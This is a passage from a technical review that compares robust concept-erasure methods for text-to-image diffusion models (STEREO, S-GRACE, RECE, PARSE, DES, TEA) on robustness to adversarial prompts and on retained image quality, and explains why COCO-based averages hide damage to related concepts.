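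STEREO also has an advantage in this test because it trains against the same kind of attack. However, Srivatsan and colleagues used different pictures of the concept for training and testing, which rules out simple memorisation.

### How much the anchors contribute

The nudity ablations compare several versions of STEREO:

| Version | ASR, Ring-A-Bell | ASR, CCE | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
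| Model discarded after the first stage | 0% | 54.73% | 50.32 | 22.76 |
| Second stage with ESD's loss and no anchors | 0% | 35.78% | 38.06 | 26.25 |
| Second stage with 1 anchor | 1.05% | 41.05% | 17.28 | 29.80 |
| Second stage with 100 anchors | 2.10% | 17.89% | 16.23 | 29.95 |
| Second stage with 200 anchors | 2.10% | 4.21% | 15.70 | 30.23 |

Restarting from the original weights is not enough to protect utility. FID is still 38.06 without anchors, and a single anchor lowers it to 17.28. The version without anchors also samples one adversarial prompt at a time instead of averaging over them, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 21 points.

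Increasing the number of anchors from one to 200 improves FID by only 1.58 but lowers the ASR under CCE by almost 37 points. Srivatsan and colleagues explain that a single anchor forces the model towards a single background. The ASR was still falling quickly between 100 and 200 anchors, so adding more might lower it further.

The learned words affect FID more. FID is 11.58 with no learned words, 13.09 with one and 15.70 with two, while the ASR under CCE falls from 46.31% to 8.42% and then to 4.21%. The second word stops about four more attacks out of 95 and raises FID by 2.61. The CLIP score hardly changes. Some of the increase in FID may not be a loss of quality, since 11.58 is well below the base model's 14.13.

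### S-GRACE: guidance from the text encoder

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, by Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), introduces S-GRACE, which fine-tunes the text encoder, as AdvUnlearn does. They measured 4 minutes for S-GRACE, 40 for STEREO, 90 for Receler and 1,170 for AdvUnlearn. S-GRACE is fast partly because its erasure loss compares the encoder's outputs directly, without running the U-Net.

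It also searches for adversarial prompts more cheaply. The usual attack loss is an average over many random noise samples and denoising steps, and S-GRACE uses a single one. A search based on so little can find an embedding that suits that one sample but no longer represents the concept. To prevent this, Yin and colleagues add a term for semantic guidance:

$$\lVert n - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c')\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\big[1 - \operatorname{sim}\big(T(c_e),\,T(c')\big)\big].$$

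Here $n$ is the noise in the sample, $T$ is the original text encoder and $\operatorname{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The first term is low when the current model, given the adversarial embedding $c'$, accurately predicts the noise in a picture of the concept. The second term keeps the meaning of $c'$ close to that of the concept's name $c_e$.

The guidance was tested on three partly erased ESD models by generating pictures from the embeddings and using CLIP to score how well the images matched the concept. The average score was 23.79 without guidance, 24.73 with it, and 26.22 for a search that used 100 samples, so guidance closed about two fifths of the gap between no guidance and the search.

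The erasure loss has three parts. For one adversarial embedding, with $T_\theta$ for the encoder in training, it is

$$\big[1+\operatorname{sim}\big(T(c_e),T_\theta(c')\big)\big] + \alpha\big[1-\operatorname{sim}\big(T(c'),T_\theta(c')\big)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{c_a}\lVert T(c_a)-T_\theta(c_a)\rVert_2^2.$$

The first part moves the output for $c'$ away from the original concept. The second keeps that output near its old position, so that the concept turns into something similar instead of something arbitrary. The third, with weight $\beta$, penalises changes to the output for 16 anchor prompts $c_a$, which are keywords from GPT-4 that often appear with the concept but are unrelated to it. The anchor prompts act as a small retain set. This penalty applies to the encoder's vectors, while AdvUnlearn's applies to the noise predictions that depend on those vectors.

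A simplified case shows how the first two parts interact. It assumes that the encoder's outputs are unit vectors, with $t$ for the concept and $a$ for the old output of the adversarial embedding, and that training can move the new output anywhere. The best new output lies in the direction $\alpha a - t$. At the usual $\alpha = 1.2$, if $a$ has a similarity of 0.6 to $t$, the new output has a similarity of −0.28 to $t$ and 0.6 to $a$. But if $a$ equals $t$, the best new output is also $t$, so nothing changes. Semantic guidance can therefore be too strong, because training erases little when the adversarial embeddings stay too close to the concept's name.

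### Results for nine concepts

Yin and colleagues generated one image for each attack prompt and measured utility on 30,000 COCO captions:

| Erased concept | Attack prompts | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, P4D | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50–142 | 90–100% | 95.92–100% | 14.05 | 31.34 |
| Nudity | 142 | 12.68% | 14.79% | 15.01 | 29.44 |
| Violence | 101 | 37.62% | 38.61% | 16.00 | 29.85 |
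| Illegal activity | 98 | 73.47% | 66.33% | 17.28 | 29.64 |
| Van Gogh | 50 | 0% | 0% | 13.87 | 31.22 |
| Picasso | 50 | 2% | 2% | 13.43 | 31.28 |
| Church | 50 | 4% | 2% | 15.97 | 30.26 |
| Parachute | 50 | 0% | 4% | 15.79 | 30.71 |
| Garbage truck | 50 | 0% | 0% | 15.84 | 30.65 |
| Tench | 50 | 2% | 0% | 14.61 | 30.32 |

Both painters' styles disappear almost completely with very little change in utility. Erasing illegal activity, by contrast, produces the worst FID in the table and leaves the highest ASR, so damage to the model does not guarantee robustness. Yin and colleagues found that the adversarial embeddings for violence and illegal activity did not represent those concepts well at any point in training, which means the encoder was learning to erase something else.

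In the S-GRACE paper's object results, S-GRACE has a lower ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk than AdvUnlearn for all four objects, by between one and seven prompts out of 50, but AdvUnlearn has a better FID and CLIP score each time. This is the usual trade-off between robustness and utility, although the paper describes the results as the best robustness "without compromising image generation utility". For garbage trucks, S-GRACE's ASR is lower by a single prompt, while its FID is worse by 1.22.

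For nudity, CCE's ASR is 59.86% against S-GRACE, 57.75% against AdvUnlearn and 5.63% against STEREO. Yin and colleagues attribute S-GRACE's weakness to its single-sample search, which finds less effective embeddings than CCE's much longer search.

The nudity-erased encoder also works in other models, but its effect on FID is puzzling. It raises FID by 0.96 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but lowers it by 1.63 in the closely related version 1.5, by about 1.4 in DreamShaper and by about 2.2 in Protogen. A change of one or two points in FID after S-GRACE is therefore weak evidence of damage or improvement. AdvUnlearn's encoder raised FID in all of these models. S-GRACE's encoder lowers the CLIP score by 1.90 in version 1.4 and by less than 1 in the others.

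### A broken model is trivially robust

The nudity ablation for S-GRACE shows why an ASR needs a utility score beside it:

| Version | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard S-GRACE | 12.68% | 15.01 | 29.44 |
| No penalty on anchors ($\beta = 0$) | 0% | 87.27 | 16.70 |
| No pull towards the old position ($\alpha = 0$) | 0% | 91.12 | 16.04 |
| 16 adversarial embeddings instead of 8 | 11.97% | 15.96 | 29.21 |
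| Anchors from Llama 3 instead of GPT-4 | 23.94% | 15.26 | 29.37 |
| No semantic guidance ($\lambda = 0$) | 73.94% | 13.36 | 31.23 |
| Stronger guidance ($\lambda = 0.5$ instead of 0.1) | 37.32% | 11.98 | 30.97 |

With $\beta$ at zero, no attack succeeds, but the model no longer generates coherent images. Its CLIP score of 16.70 is lower than that of the collapsed EraseDiff model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Yin and colleagues call such a model "trivially robust". A model that produced a plain grey square for every prompt would also have an ASR of 0% under any attack.

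Ranking these seven versions by ASR alone would select one of the two broken models. The garbage truck model, a successful erasure, also scores 0% under UnlearnDiffAtk, and only its FID of 15.84 and CLIP score of 30.65 distinguish it from a model that draws nothing recognisable.

Measuring utility easily reveals complete collapse, but partial damage is harder to interpret. A model that has become bad at drawing people will produce fewer detectable nudes, which accounts for some of its low ASR. Attacking the model with a retained concept as the target would help check for this. If an optimised prompt can't make it draw a clothed swimmer either, the low ASR for nudity is partly due to general damage.

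Huang and colleagues guard against the problem by combining three rates into a harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{100-E}+\dfrac{1}{100-R}+\dfrac{1}{A}},$$

where $E$ and $R$ are the percentages of images that show the erased object under simple and paraphrased prompts, and $A$ is the percentage of retained objects the detector finds. As $A$ approaches zero, so does $H$, however complete the erasure. Receler averages 83.2, UCE 72.0 and ESD 71.6. The drawback is that a single number fixes how much retention is worth relative to robustness, and developers will disagree about that. UCE and ESD have almost the same $H$, but UCE retains more objects and ESD resists paraphrases slightly better.

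However, a damaged model is not always robust. The model that STEREO discards after its first stage has an FID of 50.32 and a CLIP score of 22.76, yet CCE still brings back nudity in 54.73% of tests, although Ring-A-Bell never succeeds against it. The S-GRACE ablation covers only UnlearnDiffAtk, so it's unclear whether the models with an ASR of 0% would also resist CCE.

Yin and colleagues point out that doubling the number of adversarial embeddings to 16 improves robustness but lowers image quality. The robustness gain is tiny, with attacks succeeding on 17 of 142 prompts instead of 18, while FID rises by 0.95 and the CLIP score drops by 0.23. They suggest that the extra embeddings cover more of the concept but also distort more of what surrounds it.

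Taking the anchors from a different language model, Llama 3, almost doubles the attack success rate (ASR) but hardly affects utility. AdvUnlearn's retain sets showed the same pattern.

Both changes to the guidance make the model less robust but improve its utility, as one would expect if they erased less. Yin and colleagues attribute the result at $\lambda = 0.5$ to poorer adversarial embeddings. Another possible explanation, based on the simplified case above, is that the embeddings stayed so close to the concept's name that moving them did little to improve the loss.

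### Where each method locates the concept

The base models in the three papers have nearly the same utility scores, which makes the changes in utility after erasing nudity reasonably easy to compare:

| | Receler | STEREO | S-GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Modules added to the U-Net | U-Net | Text encoder |
| FID, base and erased | 14.27, 14.10 | 14.13, 15.70 | 14.05, 15.01 |
| CLIP score, base and erased | 31.32, 31.02 | 31.33, 30.23 | 31.34, 29.44 |
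| ASR, Ring-A-Bell | 1.1% | 2.10% | 5.63% |
| ASR, P4D | 31.2% | Not reported | 14.79% |
| ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | Not reported | 4.21% | 12.68% |
| ASR, CCE | Not reported | 4.21% | 59.86% |

The attack success rates are much less comparable. Yin and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk on their own 142 prompts and measured a rate of 30.99% for STEREO, about seven times the rate in STEREO's own paper, and 42.25% for Receler.

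Receler loses the least prompt fidelity, and S-GRACE loses the most. Receler's regularizer assumes that a concept occupies a region of the image that can be located from the attention to the concept's name. This assumption is reasonable for a garbage truck in a parking lot, where the truck and the background are separate. It is weaker for concepts that can appear without being named, such as nudity, because the erasers then have to detect them from the image features alone.

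STEREO treats the concept as a direction in the model's noise predictions, without assuming anything about where it appears in the picture. It does assume that training can subtract this direction and leave the rest of the scene unchanged, which fails to the extent that removing the concept also alters the rest. STEREO also follows ESD in tuning different U-Net layers for styles than for nudity and objects, which assumes that the right layers to tune depend on the type of concept.

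S-GRACE assumes that the concept occupies a region of the text encoder's output and that nearby outputs have similar meanings. If so, moving that region while holding 16 neighbouring words in place should leave most other prompts unaffected. But Bui and colleagues found that text similarity predicted damage poorly. The U-Net can also still generate whatever S-GRACE erases. S-GRACE lowers prompt fidelity by about 1.9 points, close to AdvUnlearn's 2.1 on the same encoder, even though the two methods use very different loss functions and retain sets. For nudity, much of that drop may come from editing the encoder at all.

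## RECE, PARSE, DES and TEA: erasing without retraining the image network

AdvUnlearn, AEGIS and STEREO all fine-tune part of the model against adversarial prompts, which takes from under an hour to most of a day. RECE and PARSE use linear algebra to compute a small edit to the U-Net's cross-attention layers. DES and TEA leave the U-Net unchanged and briefly fine-tune the text encoder. The RECE, PARSE, DES and TEA papers all claim little loss of utility. If those claims are right, much of the damage from the first three methods came from how they trained the model, and robustness itself may require only a small loss of utility.

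### RECE: solving for new weights

Each cross-attention layer applies two matrices to the text encoder's vectors. One produces keys, which determine where in the picture a word applies, and the other produces values, which carry the word's content. Both steps are plain matrix multiplications, so one can solve for new matrices instead of training them. UCE already did this. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced RECE, which builds on UCE.

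For each matrix, with original weights $W_0$, UCE finds the $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - W_0c_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W_0c_j\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2\lVert W-W_0\rVert_F^2.$$

The first term gives each erased concept $c_i$ the output of a replacement $c_i^*$, which for nudity is the empty prompt. The second holds the outputs for a list $P$ of retained prompts in place. The third penalises any change to the matrix, and it is the only protection for prompts on neither list. The whole expression is quadratic in $W$, so it has a single minimum, where the gradient is zero:

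$$W = W_0\Big(\sum_i c_i^*c_i^\top + A\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top + A\Big)^{-1}, \qquad A = \lambda_1\sum_j c_jc_j^\top + \lambda_2 I.$$

The solution also shows what happens to everything else. If there is one erased concept $c$, the output for some other prompt $d$ changes by

$$W_0(c^*-c)\;\frac{c^\top A^{-1}d}{1+c^\top A^{-1}c}.$$

The fraction measures how much a prompt's vector overlaps with $c$. A prompt's output moves towards the replacement if there is any overlap, and otherwise stays exactly the same. Adding a prompt to $P$ makes $A$ larger in that prompt's direction, which shrinks the fraction.

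UCE leaves gaps, because some other vector can usually make the edited matrices produce what "nudity" used to produce. RECE solves for that vector too:

$$\min_{c'}\;\sum_i\lVert W_ic' - W_{0,i}\,c\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert c'\rVert_2^2,$$

where $i$ runs over all the key and value matrices. This is again quadratic, with the solution

$$c' = \Big(\lambda I+\sum_i W_i^\top W_i\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^\top W_{0,i}\Big)c.$$

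When Gong and colleagues gave this vector to a model edited with UCE, the model generated nude figures again. RECE erases $c'$ with UCE's formula, solves for the next $c'$, and repeats. It does this three times for nudity and once for a painter's style. The procedure takes 3.4 seconds on an RTX 3090, compared with 1.2 for UCE, and changes 2.23% of the U-Net's weights.

### Why repeated edits add up

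Each round adds another change of the form given for $d$, in a new direction, so prompts that the first edit didn't affect may overlap with the second or third. The $\lambda_2$ term limits how far each round moves the matrices from where the previous round left them, but these small changes can still add up to a large one.

$c'$ can also be too large. In a simplified example, a single weight of 1 replaces the matrices, $c = 1$, the replacement is 0, there are no retained prompts and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$. The first edit lowers the weight to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so $c'$ would have to be 11 to restore the original output of 1. With a vector that long, the erasure term far outweighs the $\lambda_2$ term, and the next edit removes 99.9% of the remaining weight. With $\lambda = 0.1$ in the search, $c'$ is only 0.84 and the edit removes 88%.

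With real matrices, the direction of $c'$ also contains information needed for other prompts. When Gong and colleagues left out the $\lambda$ term, the model no longer generated good images of unrelated concepts. Raising $\lambda$ improved the CLIP score on COCO captions and kept the images closer to the base model's. The count of exposed body parts did not rise steadily with $\lambda$, although one would expect more nudity to survive.

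The number of rounds matters for the same reason. In a five-round run, the vectors from the first three rounds produced nude images and those from the last two did not. Erasing the last two would have damaged the model without any benefit, so the paper stops at three rounds.

The main results for nudity are on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 30,000 COCO captions for utility:

| Method | Exposed body parts, 4,703 prompts | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, Ring-A-Bell | FID from base model's images | CLIP score |
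|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 646 | Not reported | 83.10% | – | 31.33 |
| ESD | 121 | 66.20% | 69.72% | 3.73 | 30.45 |
| UCE | 186 | 79.58% | 33.10% | 1.82 | 31.26 |
| RECE | 66 | 65.49% | 13.38% | 2.82 | 30.95 |

Gong and colleagues computed the FID of 2.82 by comparing the erased model's images with the base model's images instead of with photographs. This is arguably the better test of retention, but it means the score is comparable only with others in the same column, not with the values of 14 to 20 elsewhere in this literature. RECE's extra rounds add 1.00 to UCE's FID and increase the loss of CLIP score from 0.07 to 0.38.

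RECE loses little utility, and Ring-A-Bell succeeds less than half as often against it as against UCE. But two thirds of UnlearnDiffAtk's attacks still succeed, about one prompt fewer than against plain ESD, so RECE is robust to only one of the two attacks. RECE removes a few vectors computed in advance, while UnlearnDiffAtk runs a new search for each test prompt.

RECE also erases female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity, a bias it inherits from the word it starts with, "nudity". In 60 images that the base model generated from that word, the detector counted 89 female body parts and one male. On the 4,703 test prompts, RECE reduced the female count from 204 to 8 and the male count from 56 to 10.

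### RECE on neighbouring flowers and dogs

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tests how RECE affects close relatives of the erased concept, which a COCO average can't show. The researchers, also using Stable Diffusion 1.4, erased one flower or dog breed and checked the retained ones with a classifier. The base model scores 100% throughout.

| Erased class | Retained accuracy, UCE | Retained accuracy, RECE | CLIP score, base and RECE |
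|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine sea holly | 61.58% | 64.85% | 32.52, 31.25 |
| Camellia | 58.18% | 70.18% | 32.55, 31.77 |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 49.12% | 61.46% | 34.97, 34.10 |
| Bluetick | 56.65% | 73.33% | 34.98, 34.51 |

RECE removed the target completely in all four cases, but between a quarter and two fifths of the retained images were no longer recognisable as their subject. Measures of general image quality barely reflect this damage. When the target was the bluetick, a hound, RECE had the lowest (best) Kernel Inception Distance, a metric related to FID, of the ten methods, yet more than a quarter of the other dogs became unrecognisable as their breed.

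RECE starts with UCE's edit and then makes more edits, so I would expect it to retain less than UCE, yet it retains more every time. The two methods probably ran with different settings. The table is therefore good evidence that closed-form edits damage neighbours, but it doesn't show that RECE's extra rounds add to that damage. The test also comes from researchers with a competing method, which did best but still lost a good deal, with retained accuracy between 75.91% and 84.24%.

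One response is to forbid certain changes instead of penalising them. *Closed Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) first computes a projection of the target concept and then restricts the edit to the left null space of known concept directions. The edit therefore has no effect on anything along those directions, but other concepts may still change, so the method still requires choosing which concepts to protect.

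### PARSE: erasing only what retained concepts don't use

PARSE, from July 2026, makes that choice by searching the model's whole vocabulary. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) argue that hand-written lists and CLIP similarity are poor guides to which words make the model generate a concept, because neither takes into account what a word does during denoising. PARSE measures this effect for every token $v$ in the text encoder's vocabulary. It takes the prompt "a photo of $v$" and records the difference between the U-Net's responses with and without the prompt, averaged over several seeds and all the denoising steps. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the same difference.

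Tokens that steer the U-Net in nearly the same direction as the target become candidates for erasure. CLIP then checks stored pictures for each candidate and drops any candidate whose pictures don't reliably show the target. If the target is "apple", for instance, this check keeps "fruit" off the erase list. Every other token in the vocabulary counts as retained.

The edit itself applies only to the values in cross-attention. Let the columns of $\mathcal{E}_0$ be the target's directions in value space and those of $\mathcal{R}$ the retained directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1. PARSE computes

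$$\mathcal{E} = \operatorname{orth}\big((I-\mathcal{R}\mathcal{R}^\top)\,\mathcal{E}_0\big), \qquad V_{\text{edited}} = (I-\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top)\,V,$$

where $\operatorname{orth}$ turns the remaining directions into a set at right angles. The first step subtracts from the target whatever it shares with retained concepts, and the second deletes what is left.

Suppose the retained direction is $(1,0)$ and the target is $(0.8,0.6)$. Deleting the target's direction would shrink the retained vector from length 1 to 0.6. PARSE deletes only $(0,1)$, which leaves the retained vector unchanged but turns the target into $(0.8,0)$, with 80% of its original length. Whether that counts as erasure depends on what the shared part contains. If it means "large vehicle on a road", a prompt for a garbage truck may produce some other truck, but if it is most of what makes a garbage truck look like one,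 the erasure fails.

This makes the size of $\mathcal{R}$ critical. The retained list has about 40,000 entries on average, but a text vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only 768 components. The value vectors for the full list would almost certainly span every available direction, and the first step would leave nothing to erase. PARSE must therefore protect a much smaller set of directions, but the published algorithm has no step for choosing them. That choice would set the balance between erasure and retention, much as $\gamma$ does in AdvUnlearn.

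The last part of PARSE looks for leaks. Like STEREO, it runs textual inversion on the edited model. With $v$ now standing for the learned word's value vector, it computes

$$r = (I-\mathcal{R}\mathcal{R}^\top)(I-\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

the part of the trigger that lies outside both the erased and the retained directions. If $r$ is longer than 0.6, PARSE adds it to the erased set and searches again, for at most five rounds. A trigger built mainly from retained directions has a short $r$ and stays in place, so a weakness of that kind would remain by design.

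Building the vocabulary index takes 4.9 hours on several H100 GPUs, but it only has to be done once per base model. Each erasure then takes 10.7 minutes on one H100.

### PARSE's near-perfect scores

Saha and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured utility on 5,000 COCO captions. They also ran older methods through the same tests:

| Method | ASR, CCE | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
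|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.85% | 82.15% | 89.92% | 14.23 | 31.36 |
| RECE | 46.79% | 54.01% | 8.66% | 14.91 | 30.91 |
| AdvUnlearn | 67.68% | 5.42% | 3.10% | 15.82 | 28.23 |
| STEREO | 5.43% | 5.41% | 3.11% | 16.71 | 29.87 |
| PARSE | 3.41% | 5.41% | 2.70% | 14.24 | 31.30 |

RECE's CLIP score drops by 0.45 here, close to the 0.38 drop in its developers' own test. PARSE matches or beats STEREO under every attack, and its FID worsens by only 0.01 and its CLIP score by only 0.06. With Van Gogh or garbage trucks erased, FID stays within 0.2 of the base model's and CLIP score within 0.07. UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeds against either of these models, while CCE succeeds 6.02% and 8.58% of the time, respectively.

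Taken at face value, this nearly abolishes the trade-off. I would not take it at face value yet, because the paper's tables have several problems:

- The figures for Monet repeat those for Van Gogh to the last digit for all eight older methods, wherever the two tables share a column. Parachutes and garbage trucks match in the same way. These can't be separate measurements.
- The text describes FID as a distance from the unedited model, but on that definition the unedited model would score about 0 and not 14.23. The comparison was presumably with photographs.
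- The UnlearnDiffAtk rate for Receler with nudity erased is 8.94%, whereas Yin and colleagues measured 42.25%.

In the ablation, adding the search for leaks lowers the nudity model's ASR under CCE from 24% to 3.41% and improves its FID from 14.70 to 14.24. The search can only delete further directions from the values, so it is hard to see why it would bring the pictures closer to normal. The effect of sparing retained directions is easier to believe. Without that step, FID is 15.20 and CLIP score is 30.70, while the attack rates hardly differ from the full method's.

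PARSE did less well in the supplement, which repeats the five-class object test used for AGE. It erased 100% and retained 86.9% by the top-five measure. Saha and colleagues call this the best balance in their comparison, which leaves out AGE. In Bui and colleagues' own test, AGE erased slightly less but retained 95.6%, close to the base model's 97.6%. PARSE loses about a tenth of what the base model could draw. This doesn't contradict the COCO scores, because erasing five classes is harder than erasing one, but the loss is too large to describe as "almost no loss".

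### DES: moving unsafe prompts inside the text encoder

Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, fine-tune only the text encoder. Their method, DES (Distorting Embedding Space), needs no attack during training. It uses 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, and for each unsafe prompt it picks the safe prompt whose vector is least similar. Calling that vector $s^*$ and the vector for "nudity" $n$, the unsafe prompt's new target is

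$$t = s^* - \beta\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}.$$

The subtraction is there because even the chosen safe vectors had some similarity to "nudity". Training then combines three losses. With a tilde for outputs of the encoder in training, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_u &= 1-\cos(\tilde u, t),\\
\mathcal{L}_n &= 1-\cos(\tilde n, e_0),\\
\mathcal{L}_s &= \big[1-\cos(\tilde s, s)\big] + \Big[1-\cos\!\Big(\tilde s+\beta\tfrac{n}{\lVert n\rVert},\, s\Big)\Big].
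\end{aligned}$$

The first loss term, $\mathcal{L}_u$, maps the unsafe prompt $u$ to its target. The second, $\mathcal{L}_n$, maps the word "nudity" to the empty prompt $e_0$, so that an attack like Ring-A-Bell can't extract a nudity direction. The third, $\mathcal{L}_s$, protects safe prompts. The total loss is $0.3\,\mathcal{L}_s + 0.7\,(\mathcal{L}_u+\mathcal{L}_n)$.

The first half of $\mathcal{L}_s$ penalizes changes in the direction of a safe prompt's vector $\tilde s$. The second half adds the nudity direction before comparing, which Ahn and Jung intend to weight the loss towards clearly safe prompts. With unit vectors and $\beta = 1$, the loss in this second half is 0.29 for an unchanged vector at right angles to "nudity" and 0.05 for an unchanged vector with a similarity of 0.8 to it.

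But besides reweighting, the second half of the loss pushes $\tilde s$ away from "nudity", since moving that way cancels the added vector and lowers the loss. Minimizing the whole loss therefore tends to keep safe prompts roughly where they were while shifting them slightly away from nudity. This is probably harmless for a prompt about a toaster, but it could remove something the picture needs if the prompt is about swimmers.

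Training takes about 90 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The results below are for erasing nudity from that model, with 10,000 COCO captions. The black-box column averages results across four sets of adversarial prompts that attackers prepared without access to the erased model, and the white-box column averages results across four attacks with full access.

| Method | ASR, black-box | ASR, white-box | FID | CLIP score |
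|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78.04% | 75.74% | 16.57 | 26.46 |
| UCE | 23.59% | 37.02% | 16.99 | 26.16 |
| ESD | 15.40% | 28.34% | 17.75 | 25.30 |
| SalUn | 3.02% | 8.96% | 21.14 | 24.78 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.44% | 7.15% | 18.94 | 23.82 |
| DES | 0.52% | 6.47% | 15.44 | 25.52 |

DES's headline ASR of 0.52% is the black-box average. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box attack, DES has an ASR of 18.31% and AdvUnlearn 19.72%, a difference of about two prompts. DES's ASR of 5.76% under CCE also looks too good, because the version of CCE in this test was probably much weaker than in other groups' tests. It succeeded only 35.13% of the time against the base model and 6.15% against AdvUnlearn, while other groups measured between 39% and 68% for AdvUnlearn.

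So DES improves on AdvUnlearn mostly in utility, losing 0.94 in CLIP score compared with AdvUnlearn's 2.64. This weakens the idea that editing the text encoder must greatly reduce prompt fidelity. It may matter more that DES has thousands of safe prompts to preserve, far more than AdvUnlearn or S-GRACE.

Ahn and Jung call DES's scores comparable to the base model's. This is fair for FID, but the loss in CLIP score is moderate at best, since it is a little smaller than ESD's but three times UCE's.

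The damage also grows with the scope of the erasure. Adding training pairs for violence and illegal activity raised FID to 19.10 and lowered CLIP score to 24.90. The average ASR across six kinds of unsafe content was 1.88%, measured on ordinary user prompts without an optimised attack. Erasing only Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4 left FID at 16.67, against 16.70 for the base model, with an ASR of 2%.

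DES also works on FLUX.1, a newer model with more than one text encoder, each of which needs its own training. The largest took 160 minutes per pass through the data on the available hardware, so the 90-second training time does not apply to FLUX.1. The abstract gives a black-box ASR of 9.47%, but the four rates in the results table average 8.86%, compared with 56.38% for the base model and 43.23% for EraseAnything, the only other erasure method tested. The abstract also describes FLUX.1's FID and CLIP score as comparable to the original's, but the main results include neither, so the evidence for utility on FLUX.1 is much weaker than the evidence for robustness.

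### TEA: making two kinds of prompt indistinguishable

DES chooses a destination for every unsafe prompt in advance. TEA, published in August 2026, lets a second network decide what still needs to change. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, have a language model write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a topless woman in garden" and "a woman in summer dress in garden". A discriminator looks at the text encoder's output for each token and estimates the probability $D$ that it came from the unsafe prompt. The encoder then trains to fool it, by minimising the average over the unsafe prompt's tokens of

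$$-\log\big(1-D(\tilde h_t)\big),$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is the encoder's output for token $t$. The two networks take turns. If the discriminator can't tell the prompts apart, the U-Net should have nothing to go on either.

A bound makes this more precise. Let $R_c$ be the probability that the erased model draws the concept for an unsafe prompt and $R_a$ the same probability for a harmless one. Then

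$$R_c \le R_a + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}},$$

where $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the largest gap, over a class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, between how often a classifier flags the two kinds of prompt. If the best classifier flags 60% of the unsafe prompts and 45% of the harmless ones, and harmless prompts lead to nudity 1% of the time, then unsafe prompts lead to it at most 16% of the time.

The bound has two limitations. The class has to include classifiers that can predict from a text vector how likely the image network is to draw the concept, and fooling one small discriminator doesn't show that all of them would fail. The bound also applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the unsafe prompts. Prompts that an attacker optimises after training don't come from that distribution, so evidence of robustness against them has to come from experiments.

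The bound also does not protect utility. An encoder that gave every prompt the same vector would satisfy it, provided that vector did not produce nudity. TEA therefore adds a preservation loss, which uses cosine similarity to keep the harmless prompts' token vectors close to the original encoder's. These prompts are close to the erased concept, mostly the same scene with clothes on, and should be among those that erasure disturbs most. AdvUnlearn's list of objects covers people much less. But TEA's loss does not cover objects such as toasters or trains, so preserving them depends on the training being short and the change small.

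Farashah and colleagues' method takes a few seconds to train. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, they claim the best robustness among the methods they compared, under both black-box and white-box attacks, and they claim that generation quality is preserved on benign prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which replaces the U-Net with a transformer and adds a different kind of text encoder, they claim the lowest attack success rate, but their abstract includes no separate claim about retained prompts. Preserved quality on version 1.4 would not establish the same for 3.5, since AEGIS behaved quite differently on two much more closely related versions.

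## Damage to related and unrelated concepts that COCO averages miss

Most claims that a robust method reduces utility only slightly are based on FID and the average CLIP score over COCO captions. Both scores summarise thousands of images, so a model can lose a few other concepts completely after erasure while its scores barely change. Four benchmarks from 2025 test for such losses directly. In all four, erasure damages concepts close to the erased one, but their results differ on whether robust methods cause more of this damage.

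### Why the average stays flat

Suppose a developer erases "horse" and tests the model on 10,000 captions, of which 100 mention donkeys or zebras. These numbers are invented:

| Captions | Number | CLIP score, base | CLIP score, erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donkeys and zebras | 100 | 0.311 | 0.200 |
| Everything else | 9,900 | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.3110 | 0.3109 |

A score of 0.200 is only 0.020 above that of the collapsed EraseDiff model, so this model has mostly lost the ability to generate donkeys and zebras. But in the average, a gain of 0.001 on everything else offsets about nine tenths of the loss, and both models score 0.311 to three decimals.

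If a share $p$ of the captions loses $d$ points each, the average falls by $pd$. For many concepts, such as lynxes and ukuleles, $p$ is close to zero because captions of everyday photographs seldom mention them. A model that can no longer draw them therefore loses almost nothing on COCO.

FID can be even less sensitive. If the affected images shift by $v$ in the classifier's feature space, the mean of the whole set shifts by $pv$, and the first term of FID becomes

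$$\lVert m + pv - m_w\rVert^2 = \lVert m-m_w\rVert^2 + 2p\,v\cdot(m-m_w) + p^2\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

With $p = 0.01$, the last term is a ten-thousandth of the squared shift. The middle term is usually larger, but it can be negative, so losing a concept can improve FID. This could happen, for example, if the model replaces donkeys with empty fields that look more like COCO photographs.

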